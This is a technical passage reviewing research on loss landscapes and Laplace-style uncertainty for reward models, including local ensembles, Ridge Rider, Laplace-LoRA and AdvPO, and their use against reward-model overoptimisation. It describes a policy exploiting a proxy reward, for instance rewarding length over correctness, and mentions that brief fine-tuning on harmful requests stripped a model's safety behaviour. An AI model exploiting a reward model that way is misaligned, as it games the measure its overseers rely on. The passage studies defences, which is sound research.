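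Fine-tuned models do not always share a basin. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The models formed two groups, of 88 and 12, and the loss rose along straight lines between models in different groups.

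On ordinary test sentences, the larger group averaged 84.4% accuracy and the smaller one 83.9%. The difference was much larger on pairs that share their words but not their meaning, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", where the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. The smaller group had learned to look at which words the sentences shared and ignore their structure. This resembles a reward model that learns length instead of correctness.

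Two further results support the argument about locality. When Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons of different runs, the best match left the neurons in their original order, so the two groups of models are probably not permuted copies of each other. They also found that the sharpness of the loss around a model was a poor predictor of which strategy it had learned, whereas its basin was a good predictor. They defined sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the solution, which is close but not identical to what a Hessian measures. Curved paths of nearly constant loss connected models from the two groups, and many models along these paths did badly on the rearranged sentences.

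The rarer solution can be the better one. Of 48 models that judged whether sentences were grammatical, one lay apart from the rest and did better than they did on sentences from unfamiliar sources. A Gaussian around any of the other 47 would have missed it.

The split between groups is not universal either. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear groups, although the ridges between its models were about as high as BERT's. Training BERT's output layer before the rest of the network also weakened the split. *WARM* includes this step, which may partly explain why its reward models connect.

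### Newer language models

More recent experiments give mixed results on whether longer pretraining removes the problem. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both on identical data in identical order. In networks trained from scratch, changing a single weight early in training was enough to put a ridge between the final networks. Pretrained networks tolerated much larger changes. But on some tasks, the BERT models pretrained longest ended up with the highest ridges between copies, and longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a newer language model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, less stable.

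Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the loss on straight lines between language models and their instruction-tuned versions. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters had no ridge. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose by 2.68 nats per token, which is enough to ruin its predictions. It rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats for versions of Qwen2.5 further pretrained on code or mathematics. However, these lines join a model to its own descendant, and Wang measured the loss on general text. Two reward models could each connect to their common ancestor without a ridge and still have one between them.

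*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) provides a closer test of independent runs. It fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using stochastic gradient descent and a different tiny training set for each run. On all three datasets tested, the loss had no ridge along straight lines between the resulting models, and it was lower between the models than at either end.

A model's behaviour can vary within a wide basin. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of language models and found that benchmark scores hardly changed until the noise passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. But moving the weights a short distance in the worst direction destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on harmful requests for ten steps removed its safety behaviour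 but left its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact, so by those benchmarks it was still in its basin.

Of these experiments, only *WARM* tested reward models. Whether reward models share a basin affects what the curvature can reveal. If the training loss is convex along the line between two solutions, equal at both ends and no lower in between, it is flat along the whole line. The data then add no curvature at θ̂ in that direction, so the Gaussian keeps the prior's width there, which may be enough to include the other solution. If a ridge separates the two, as in the θ² example, the curvature at θ̂ can be high in the direction of the other solution, even though both fit equally well.

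## Do the flat directions of the loss lead to other solutions?

If fine-tuned reward models share a basin, the alternatives to a trained model may lie along its flat directions. After a short move from θ̂ along a direction of zero curvature, the model fits every training comparison as well as before. If the move changes the score of some new response, the training data did not determine that score. This is the best argument for estimating uncertainty from curvature, and it applies to many directions because each comparison adds curvature to the GGN along at most one. The main training set in *RewardUQ* has about 62,000 comparisons. With the 6 million LoRA weights of Yang and colleagues, a set of that size would leave about 99% of the directions flat.

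### Which flat directions matter

Many flat directions do not lead to other solutions. Moving along a flat direction v changes a response's score by jᵀv to first order, where j is the gradient of that score with respect to the parameters. If v comes from a continuous parameter symmetry, jᵀv is zero for every input because the function stays the same. A direction that leads to a different solution leaves the score difference in each training comparison unchanged to first order, but changes it for some other pair of responses.

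The three-weight reward model from the section on symmetries has one flat direction of each kind. At the balanced weights, the reward for a response that is both correct and flattering has the gradient (1, 1, 1). The dot product of this gradient with the valley's tangent, (1, −1, 0), is 0, and its dot product with the direction of w₃, the weight on flattery, is 1. A developer would therefore learn little from counting flat directions. Taking their dot products with the reward gradients for new responses is more useful because it removes the symmetries automatically.

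This check works only to first order. In the earlier example of two solutions on a circle of zero loss, the path between them starts in a direction that initially changes no score, but following the path to the other solution reverses the test score.

### Local ensembles

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, built a detector on this idea. They call a prediction underdetermined if many different predictions are equally consistent with the training data and the type of model. Their score measures how much of the prediction's gradient lies in the flat subspace:

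score = ‖(I − VVᵀ)j‖,

where the columns of V are the m eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues. They prove that, to first order, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction when the parameters vary at random within the flat subspace. The networks reached by such variations are the "local ensemble".

Small eigenvalues are hard to estimate, so the method finds the steep directions, removes them, and treats the remaining subspace as flat. It finds them with Lanczos iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian and gives good estimates of the m steepest eigenvectors after about m rounds. This requires only Hessian-vector products, not the full Hessian. If m is too small, the remaining subspace still includes directions that the data constrain, and if m is too large, it leaves out some that the data don't constrain.

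The Laplace variance uses the same ingredients with different weights. Write cₖ for the component of j along the k-th eigenvector and λₖ for the corresponding eigenvalue. Then

Laplace variance = Σₖ cₖ²/(λₖ + α), and squared local-ensemble score = Σ cₖ² over k > m.

Madras and colleagues write the Laplace variance without α and argue that it breaks down when some eigenvalues are close to zero, which is when predictions are underdetermined. With a prior, the variance stays finite. If we multiply it by α and let α shrink to zero, only the directions with zero curvature still contribute, and the result is the squared local-ensemble score. Unlike Laplace, local ensembles ignore the uncertainty that noisy labels leave in the steep directions. In the two-feature linear example with m = 1, the local-ensemble score is 0 for the pair differing by (1, 1) and 1.41 for the pair differing by (1, −1),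 compared with 0.30 and 1.41 under Laplace.

Madras and colleagues tested whether the score predicts how much predictions vary across retrained networks. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds on each of four tabular datasets, then compared the score for each test input with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions.

| Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Wine | 0.87 |
| Boston | 0.76 |
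| Abalone | 0.76 |
| Diabetes | 0.50 |

This is good evidence for curvature, because the retrained networks need not lie in one basin. But the scores are averages over all 20 networks, so a developer with one network would probably see a weaker relationship. Both quantities may also rise just because an input is unusual, and the comparison includes no simpler measure of unusualness.

A second experiment addresses that doubt. Madras and colleagues added features to the same datasets, each a fixed mixture of two existing ones, so a network could rely on either the new feature or the originals. In some test inputs, they drew the new features independently of the originals, so each feature still took ordinary values but the combination was new. Local ensembles detected these inputs better than three methods based on distance to the nearest training example.

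### Faces, glasses and hats

Madras and colleagues ran a harder test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. They chose one attribute as the label to predict and another as a confound, and kept only the training images where the two agreed. In one version, every man in the training set wore glasses and no woman did. They trained a network with 1.37 million parameters and tested it both on images where the attributes agreed and on images where they conflicted.

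The network learned the confound. It was wrong on 1–6% of the images where the attributes agreed and on 90–98% of those where they conflicted. A network that detected only glasses or a hat would be wrong on every conflicting image.

To test whether the flat directions give any warning of this, Madras and colleagues measured how well each score picked out the conflicting images. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a random conflicting image gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. One version of their score uses the gradient of the prediction. The other computes a score from the gradient of the loss for each possible label and keeps the smaller one, since the true label is unknown. The table also shows a simple alternative, a score that is high when the network's highest class probability is low.

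| | Male, eyeglasses | Male, hat | Attractive, eyeglasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error where attributes agreed | 3% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Error where they conflicted | 98% | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| AUC, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| AUC, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |
| AUC, maximum probability | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |

Madras and colleagues say their method does best in most of the four settings, which is true if we take the better of its loss-gradient and prediction-gradient versions in each setting. A developer could not make that choice without labelled examples of the conflict. The loss gradient equals the prediction gradient times a factor that is largest when the network is undecided, so the loss version mixes curvature with ordinary confidence. Its AUC is always within 0.032 of that of maximum probability. The prediction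 version depends less directly on confidence, and its AUC ranges from 0.364 to 0.582. In the first setting, it tended to rate the conflicting images as less doubtful than the others.

Incomplete training may be part of the problem. The Hessians had some sizeable negative eigenvalues, which were relatively smaller in the two settings where local ensembles clearly beat the alternatives. Madras and colleagues suggest that the networks in the other settings were not close enough to a minimum. They also acknowledge that their method does not fully replace trained ensembles, "which can characterize more complexity in the loss landscape such as multiple modes".

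### A feature that never developed

The method may have done better on the tabular data because the competing features were inputs to the network, so a small change in the first layer's weights could switch the network from one feature to the other. In CelebA, the network had to learn to recognise each attribute from pixels, and once it could recognise glasses, learning anything else would have done little to reduce the loss.

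A reward model with four weights shows how this hides an alternative. Let the reward be

w₁w₂ × correct + w₃w₄ × long,

so that each feature has to pass through two weights. In each of 100 training comparisons, one response is 1 unit higher on correctness and 2 units higher on length, and annotators choose it 89 times. All weights with w₁w₂ + 2w₃w₄ = 2.09 fit the data equally well. Suppose the four weights start at 0.01, and gradient descent trains them in small steps without a weight penalty. The length weights grow faster because the responses differ more in length. By the time the data are well fitted, the model gives 1.04 points per unit of length and 0.01 per unit of correctness.

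This model prefers a long wrong answer to a short correct one by 2.07 points. With α = 1, linearised Laplace gives that difference a standard deviation of 0.43, so a tie is almost five standard deviations away. The local-ensemble score, which uses only the flat directions, is 0.29. However, a path of constant training loss leads from this model to one that rewards only correctness. The curvature at θ̂ barely reflects this path because a small change in either weight barely affects the product w₁w₂, whose gradient with respect to w₁ is w₂, only 0.1. In the linear model, where each feature had a single weight, the same kind of pair had a standard deviation of 1.41.

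The data leave the choice between correctness and length equally open in both models, but the trained networks differ in how far they have developed the feature they do not use. A reward model fine-tuned from a large language model probably starts with usable features for both correctness and length, so its flat directions would be more informative than those of a face classifier trained from scratch.

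### A posterior made only of flat directions

In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) turn the same idea into a posterior. They use a Gaussian centred at θ̂, with variance 1/α in every direction in the GGN's kernel and zero variance in directions orthogonal to it. This kernel is also the null space of the Fisher information matrix.

In the linearised network, every sample from this Gaussian gives the same training predictions as θ̂. The prediction for a new input varies across samples if its gradient is not a linear combination of the training gradients. The Gaussian's covariance differs from the full Laplace covariance by at most 1/(τ + α) in any direction, where τ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the GGN. The two covariances are therefore close if the data constrain each direction either firmly or not at all.

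To draw a sample, the algorithm starts with a random step and removes the part that would change the predictions on the first batch of training data. It does the same for the second batch, and so on. Removing the part for one batch can bring back a little of the part for another, so the algorithm cycles through the batches until the step changes almost none of the predictions. This takes about as much computation as training for the same number of passes through the data. Miani and colleagues applied it to vision transformers with 28 million parameters.

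The method is intended for data with little noise, such as images with clear labels, and preference data are noisier. In the two-feature example, the kernel posterior's standard deviation for a pair like those in training is zero instead of 0.30. The kernel posterior would show a developer where the training comparisons are irrelevant, but not where there are too few of them.

Scoring one response requires only its variance, which is the squared local-ensemble score divided by α. Computing this with Lanczos iteration takes a lot of memory, because the iteration has to keep every eigenvector. The 3,000 eigenvectors in the CelebA test have 1.37 million entries each, or about 4 billion numbers in total. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) compresses each vector as soon as the iteration produces it, using a random transform that approximately preserves lengths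 and angles, and then makes the compressed vectors orthogonal to one another. The squared score is the squared length of j minus the squared length of its part in the steep directions, and the compressed vectors are enough to estimate that part. The memory they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

The group tested the compressed score on unfamiliar images, limiting every method to the memory needed for three copies of the network. They compared the score with several methods, including a deep ensemble, which measures disagreement between independently trained networks.

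| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Compressed score | Low-rank Laplace | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Compression raises the AUC in the last two rows because more directions fit in the same memory. Uncompressed local ensembles scored the same as low-rank Laplace in all three rows, as we would expect from their similar formulas. In the first row, however, all three curvature methods scored clothing as more familiar than the digits the network had trained on, and only the ensemble scored it as less familiar. For a network with 200 million parameters trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the compressed score's AUC ranged from 0.37 to 0.83 across eight classes left out of training.

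On ordinary test images, the kernel posterior made almost the same predictions as the original network. Across four datasets, no measure of accuracy or calibration changed by more than 0.001.

This success is consistent with the finding by Roy and colleagues that steps in the kernel make sampled Laplace underfit, because the kernel posterior predicts with the linearised network. The same steps would still spoil the fit of the real network. A sample from the kernel posterior can therefore show that a response's score is doubtful, even if a developer could not use the sampled weights as an alternative reward model. A search for usable weights has to correct its direction as it goes.

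### Ridge Rider

In *Ridge Rider*, Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020) search this way, but they start from a saddle instead of a minimum. At a saddle the gradient is zero and the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. The loss falls both ways along each eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, and the two ways may lead to different solutions.

Ordinary gradient descent rarely explores the different descent directions near a saddle. Each step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The displacement with the most negative λ grows fastest and soon dominates, so runs from nearby starting points tend to go the same way. Ridge Rider follows the different directions separately.

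1. Find a saddle that all the symmetries of the loss leave unchanged. For a neural network, weights close to zero are a good approximation.
2. Compute the eigenvectors with the most negative eigenvalues, and make a copy of the network for each direction to explore.
3. Move each copy a short step along its eigenvector, called a ridge.
4. Recompute the eigenvectors at the new point, choose the one closest to the previous direction, and step again.
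5. When the loss stops falling or the ridge changes direction too sharply, branch again from step 2. Where no negative curvature remains, finish with gradient descent.

Parker-Holder and colleagues first tested this on decision trees, in which an agent chooses left or right at each node and receives a reward of 10 or −1 at the end. Each ending with a reward of 10 is a separate solution. On random trees of depth 4 to 10, Ridge Rider often found more than 90% of the solutions, while gradient descent found at most 50% with the same number of steps. Following random directions from the saddle also did poorly, so the eigenvectors helped beyond adding variety.

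Parker-Holder and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits by following ridges. When they kept the initial eigenvector fixed, accuracy never passed 90%, even after a search over 2,000 settings. With random downhill directions, it stayed below 30%. The choice of ridge also changed which digits the network learned first, but this does not show that the finished networks differed.

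Symmetries are easier to recognise at such a saddle. If N interchangeable groups of m parameters have equal values, a Hessian for n parameters has at most n − m(N − 2) distinct eigenvalues. Repeated eigenvalues therefore suggest copies of one solution. Parker-Holder and colleagues used this in a game where two separately trained players are rewarded only if they choose the same lever out of ten. Seven levers give a reward of 1, two give 0.8 and one gives 0.6. Players who choose at random among the seven match only one time in seven. The 0.6 lever has no equivalent, so separate runs can identify it by the same ridge. Players from these runs chose it and received the full 0.6.

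The experiment closest to the problem of correctness and length used coloured digits. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, but 25% of the labels were wrong. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data but 17.8% on the test data, because the network relied on colour. A version of Ridge Rider that searched for a ridge common to both training sets reached 65.5% on the training data and 58.4% on the test data at its best point, nine steps along the ridge. Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed for such problems, reached 65.7% on the test data.

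This result depended on the link between colour and label differing between the two training sets, which let the method tell a stable feature from an unstable one. Preference data may lack such a difference, for example if the longer answer is always the correct one. The digit-based solution also fitted the training data worse than the colour-based one, so it was not an alternative solution in the sense used here.

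Ridge Rider needs far more computation than gradient descent. The exact version recomputes all the Hessian's eigenvectors after every step. The approximate version corrects one eigenvector with Hessian-vector products, but the run that reached 98% on digits made 236 corrections per step. The number of routes also grows quickly, since following six ridges in two directions each at every branching point gives 1,728 routes after three rounds. Parker-Holder and colleagues say that harder problems will require better ways to handle noise and to compute eigenvectors from the middle of the spectrum.

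### The same loss from a minimum and from a saddle

Whether the Hessian helps locate other solutions depends on where it is computed. In the θ² example, the curvature of 400 at θ = 1 does not show that there is another solution at −1. At θ = 0, however, the curvature is −200, and the loss falls in both directions, towards the two solutions. The θ|θ| model has the same derivatives at θ = 1, but at 0 its loss falls only to the right.

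The four-weight reward model shows the same contrast. When all its weights are zero, the gradient is zero and the Hessian's eigenvalues are −78, −39, 39 and 78. The eigenvector for −78 raises both length weights, and the one for −39 raises both correctness weights. Gradient descent from nearby ends with a model that rewards length. Following the correctness direction until the loss stops falling gives a model with 2.09 points for correctness and none for length, which is very unlikely under the Gaussian around the first model. Going the opposite way along either eigenvector only gives a copy of the same reward model, because two negative weights have a positive product.

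Even at a saddle, the eigenvectors do not always separate the features. If the training responses differed equally in correctness and length, both negative eigenvalues would be −39. Any mixture of the two eigenvectors would then also be an eigenvector, so the algorithm might follow a direction that combines correctness and length.

Fine-tuning also starts far from the near-zero weights that Ridge Rider uses, but LoRA has a comparable saddle at A = B = 0, where the gradients of both factors vanish. The curvature there comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. Without a weight penalty, the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues are plus and minus the singular values of that gradient matrix, each repeated r times because the adapter's r components are interchangeable. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, but a developer could in principle follow ridges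 from this saddle. But if the signals for correctness and length always entered the layer together in the same proportion, the leading ridge would combine them.

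## Does Laplace uncertainty reduce the exploitation of reward models?

A developer can guard against overoptimisation without knowing which alternative reward function is right. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from each response's score that increases with the uncertainty in its reward. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning then favour a response less when the training data do not support its high score.

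### Penalising uncertain scores

Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Laplace-LoRA. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large gold reward model replaced human judgement. The gold model had 7 billion parameters. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each training prompt, the gold model chose between them, and a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters learned from its choices.

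They then generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 validation prompts and ranked them either by the proxy's ordinary score r or by one of two penalised scores,

r − ks or r − ks²,

where s is the standard deviation from linearised Laplace and k sets the strength of the penalty. They tried values of k from 1 to 30.

The estimates for every n used the same 12,500 responses. If we sort N responses from worst to best by the score used for selection, the i-th is the best of n random draws with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C counts combinations. For three responses and n = 2, this probability is 2/3 for the top response and 1/3 for the middle one. Averaging the gold scores, weighted by these probabilities, gives the expected quality of best-of-n sampling without repeated draws.

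With the ordinary score, the gold score began to fall when n became very large. Yang and colleagues report considerable gains from both penalties. The two performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, especially at smaller n. The penalties also grew with n, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the Laplace approximation detects unfamiliar responses.

In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Yang and colleagues study a single reward model and draw conclusions only about best-of-n sampling. In the July 2024 version, they add curves for an ensemble of reward models, with and without Laplace, but don't give numbers for how much difference Laplace makes to the ensemble. They also conclude that the method helps in reinforcement learning, but describe no experiment that tests this.

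A developer could also avoid the fall in the gold score by using a smaller n. The penalty improves on that only if it raises the highest gold score, and the text doesn't state the highest score with or without it. The formula for how far best-of-n sampling diverges from the original language model also has a sign error. The correct formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 8.4 for n = 12,500, but the printed formula adds the second term and gives 10.4. This doesn't affect which method is better at a given n.

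When Yang and colleagues raised k above 10, performance fell more with the standard-deviation penalty than with the variance penalty. That may be partly because the penalties have different units. If s is 0.2, ks is five times as large as ks², so the same k does not give the same caution. The variance penalty also works better when all responses to a prompt share an uncertain offset. An independent offset adds the same amount to every variance, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but it shrinks the differences between standard deviations.

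### Good responses with uncertain scores

The two-feature reward model has trained weights of 1 for correctness and 1 for length, but the training comparisons determine only their sum. Suppose annotators care only about correctness, so the true weights are 2 and 0. A language model writes three responses to a prompt, and the developer scores them with the penalized reward r − s.

| Response (correctness, length) | Proxy score | Standard deviation | Penalised score | True reward |
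|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 1) | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Very correct (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Very long (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0 |

With the penalty, the ordinary response scores highest, which avoids the long, worthless response but also gives up the best one. The Gaussian cannot favour either of those two responses over the other, because a reward for correctness and a reward for length fit the training data equally well.

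Whether the penalty helps depends on which kind of uncertain response the language model writes more often. If more than 40% of the responses with a proxy score of 2.5 are very correct, choosing among them at random gives a higher average reward than the ordinary response. If only 10% are, the average is 0.5, and the ordinary response is clearly better. Length is usually easier to produce than correctness, so a penalty may often help in practice. But a gain in the gold score shows only that the uncertain responses were worse on average than their replacements, not that the Gaussian identified the reward function that annotators had in mind.

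The downside of caution also makes k hard to choose. In an experiment, researchers can use the gold model to see when the penalty becomes too strong, but in practice a developer has no gold model, and the proxy's own score is always higher with a weaker penalty.

### AdvPO

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, describe a less cautious method called AdvPO. It treats only the last layer's weights φ as uncertain. A response whose last-layer features are e has the score φᵀe. Around the trained weights φ̂, AdvPO places an ellipsoid of plausible alternatives,

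(φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) ≤ b², with M = λI + Σ eeᵀ,

where b sets the size of the ellipsoid, λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and the sum runs over every chosen and rejected response in the training data. The uncertainty of one score is b√(eᵀM⁻¹e). This has the same form as the Laplace standard deviation of a last-layer model, with M in place of the Hessian.

The penalties above use the worst-case weights for each response separately. AdvPO instead finds the single set of weights in the ellipsoid that gives the language model's responses the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference responses. It then trains the language model to increase its reward under those weights. If g is the average difference in features between the language model's responses and the references, the resulting penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

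Suppose half of the language model's responses are more correct and shorter than the references, a difference of (1, −1), and half are less correct and longer, a difference of (−1, 1). With the Laplace covariance, the reward for each difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, so penalising the responses separately subtracts 1.41 on average. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because the differences average to zero, so any weights that lower one half's reward raise the other's by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties. AdvPO is therefore less pessimistic, but only an experiment can show whether that gives better responses.

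One experiment used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, with 30% of the training labels flipped at random. A language model was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. As training went on, the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened, and the Laplace uncertainty rose with it. On a summarisation dataset, the disagreement between three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well. A Gaussian process, another Bayesian measure, gave a false alarm on the same dataset. Its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold scores were still close.

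The gold score stayed high under AdvPO but fell under plain PPO. However, Zhang and colleagues had removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, to make overoptimisation as severe as possible. The experiment therefore doesn't show that using uncertainty works better than this simpler penalty.

They restored the usual penalty for a second experiment, which used human preference data. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when the two results conflicted or GPT-4 rated the pair a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summarisation prompts.

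| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO against separate penalties | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

Much of the large gain on summaries seems to come from the reference responses, which Zhang and colleagues say are of considerable quality on that dataset. AdvPO without references lost to the full method by almost exactly the same margin as plain PPO did. When PPO also used references, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 points to 16 (55 wins to 39). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in eight. The references mattered less on dialogue, but all the margins there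 were small.

The way Zhang and colleagues chose when to stop training may also have favoured AdvPO. They kept the PPO model with the highest reward on validation prompts, which can be overoptimised. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising. Adding this requirement to PPO would show how much of AdvPO's gain comes from stopping in time.

They chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by watching the uncertainty and the validation reward. If the ellipsoid is too small, it may exclude the true reward, and if it is too large, the language model learns little. The choice of k involves the same trade-off.

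### Familiar responses, missing comparisons

The Hessian of a Bradley–Terry loss is built from the differences between the two responses in each pair, because a comparison gives no information about what they share. AdvPO's matrix M is instead built from the responses themselves, as if annotators had scored each one separately. M therefore measures how similar a response is to the training responses, whether or not the comparisons rule out alternative solutions that give it a different reward.

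Suppose the training data contain four kinds of response to the same prompts, with correctness and length of (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Annotators compare the first kind with the second, and the third with the fourth, 50 times each. Every pair again differs by (1, 1), so the comparisons cannot separate the effect of correctness from that of length. For a new pair that differs by (1, −1), Laplace gives a standard deviation of 1.41, as before. With λ = b = 1, AdvPO's formula gives 0.14 for the same pair, because the training responses vary along (1, −1) even though no comparison does. With a hundred times as many comparisons of the same kind, AdvPO's value falls to 0.014 while Laplace's stays at 1.41.

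The difference also appears in the worst-case weights, which define an alternative reward function that a developer could inspect. Suppose the language model has learned to write responses that are one unit longer than the references but no more correct. A search within one standard deviation under the Laplace covariance would return weights of 1.66 for correctness and 0.28 for length. These weights mostly reward correctness and fit the training comparisons almost as well as the original weights. With M and b = 1, the search returns 1.05 and 0.92, which are close to the original weights.

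Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that their measure rose with the gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that measuring familiarity can be enough to detect overoptimisation. Familiarity could also explain the gains that Yang and colleagues found, since Laplace variance also tends to be large for responses unlike any in the training data. A simple penalty on distance from the training responses might have worked just as well, but Yang and colleagues did not include one.

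An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the training responses fixed and changing only how they are paired. In the example, annotators would now compare (1, 0) with (0, 1), and (2, 1) with (1, 2), so that the more correct response in every pair is the shorter one. Because the responses are the same, M does not change if the features are fixed. But if annotators choose the more correct response 89 times out of 100, the Laplace standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 0.30 for a pair differing by (1, −1) and rises from 0.30 to 1.41 for a pair differing by (1, 1).

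A developer could train a real reward model on each set of pairs, then check whether its uncertainty changes with the pairing and whether the penalty prevents the errors that each pairing does not rule out. If the uncertainty is the same under both pairings, it measures familiarity. Nobody appears to have run this test on a reward model. Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did not vary the pairing. The closest evidence comes from Madras and colleagues, who studied confounded features in classifiers and got mixed results.

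### Asking for the missing comparison

A developer who can still collect labels can collect them for uncertain responses instead of avoiding those responses. In the example above, comparing the very correct response with the very long one would show which deserves its score, and the penalty on the correct one would then shrink.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes a November 2025 test of this approach that used a 70-million-parameter model as both the language model and the reward model. For each prompt, the language model writes several responses. The method draws one set of last-layer weights from the Laplace Gaussian and selects the response that scores highest under them. It then picks a rival using a weighted combination of the rival's predicted score and the uncertainty in its probability of losing to the first response.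 An offset shared by both responses' scores does not affect this uncertainty.

Another reward model, trained on a large preference dataset, labeled the pairs in place of human annotators. The table gives the percentage of new comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly after training on pairs chosen in each way. A mixing weight of 0 uses only uncertainty to choose the rival, and a weight of 1 uses only predicted scores.

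| Training comparisons | Random pairs | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 59.7 | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 61.6 | 61.5 | 63.5 |

Every setting beat choosing pairs at random, but the evidence for Laplace itself is weaker. In the larger test, choosing the second response purely by uncertainty gave the smallest improvement, and ignoring uncertainty in that step gave the largest. The researchers suggest that exploration becomes less useful once the reward model is more accurate. Laplace still influenced the choice of the first response, and they did not test choosing high-scoring pairs without it, so part of the gain may come from comparing good responses with each other.

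The accuracies are also low, given that guessing would score 50%, and the random baseline was no more accurate with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400. The researchers measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not evaluate a language model trained against it, so the test provides no direct evidence about exploitation.

### Laplace against its rivals

The largest reward model in these tests has 7 billion parameters, and it used AdvPO's ellipsoid instead of a Laplace covariance. The best evidence on Laplace-LoRA for models of that size comes from multiple-choice questions. In June 2026, Samplawski and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA with eight other methods in the Bayesian Adaptation Gym benchmark. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, on difficult science questions. BLoB learns a variance for each entry of the LoRA matrix A during fine-tuning.

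| Model parameters | Fine-tuning alone | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36.3 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 20.0 | 6.4 | 18.3 | 7.2 |
| 4 billion | 10.0 | 2.6 | 31.9 | 3.1 |
| 8 billion | 7.9 | 2.8 | 42.9 | 3.0 |
| 14 billion | 5.7 | 1.9 | 45.7 | 3.4 |

Laplace-LoRA greatly improved the smallest model's calibration but made the largest model's much worse. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, answered 90% of the questions correctly with Laplace, so overconfidence can account for at most 10 of the 46 points of calibration error. The rest must be underconfidence, which means the Gaussian was far too wide. The prior may be one reason. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original implementation, and a prior precision that suits one model may be too low for another.

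But when they trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 common-sense questions, Laplace-LoRA gave the best probability forecasts of the nine methods, measured by the average log probability of the correct answer. They conclude that its performance is inconsistent across datasets and that its memory use limits it on larger models.

A Gaussian that is too wide by the same factor everywhere would do little harm to a penalised reward, because a smaller k would compensate. The choice between responses depends on which scores are more uncertain than others. Samplawski and colleagues came closer to testing this by using each method to select its own training data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match graphs to equations, starting with ten labelled examples. Each round added the ten examples, out of 1,000 random candidates, on which the predictions of the method's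 plausible models differed most.

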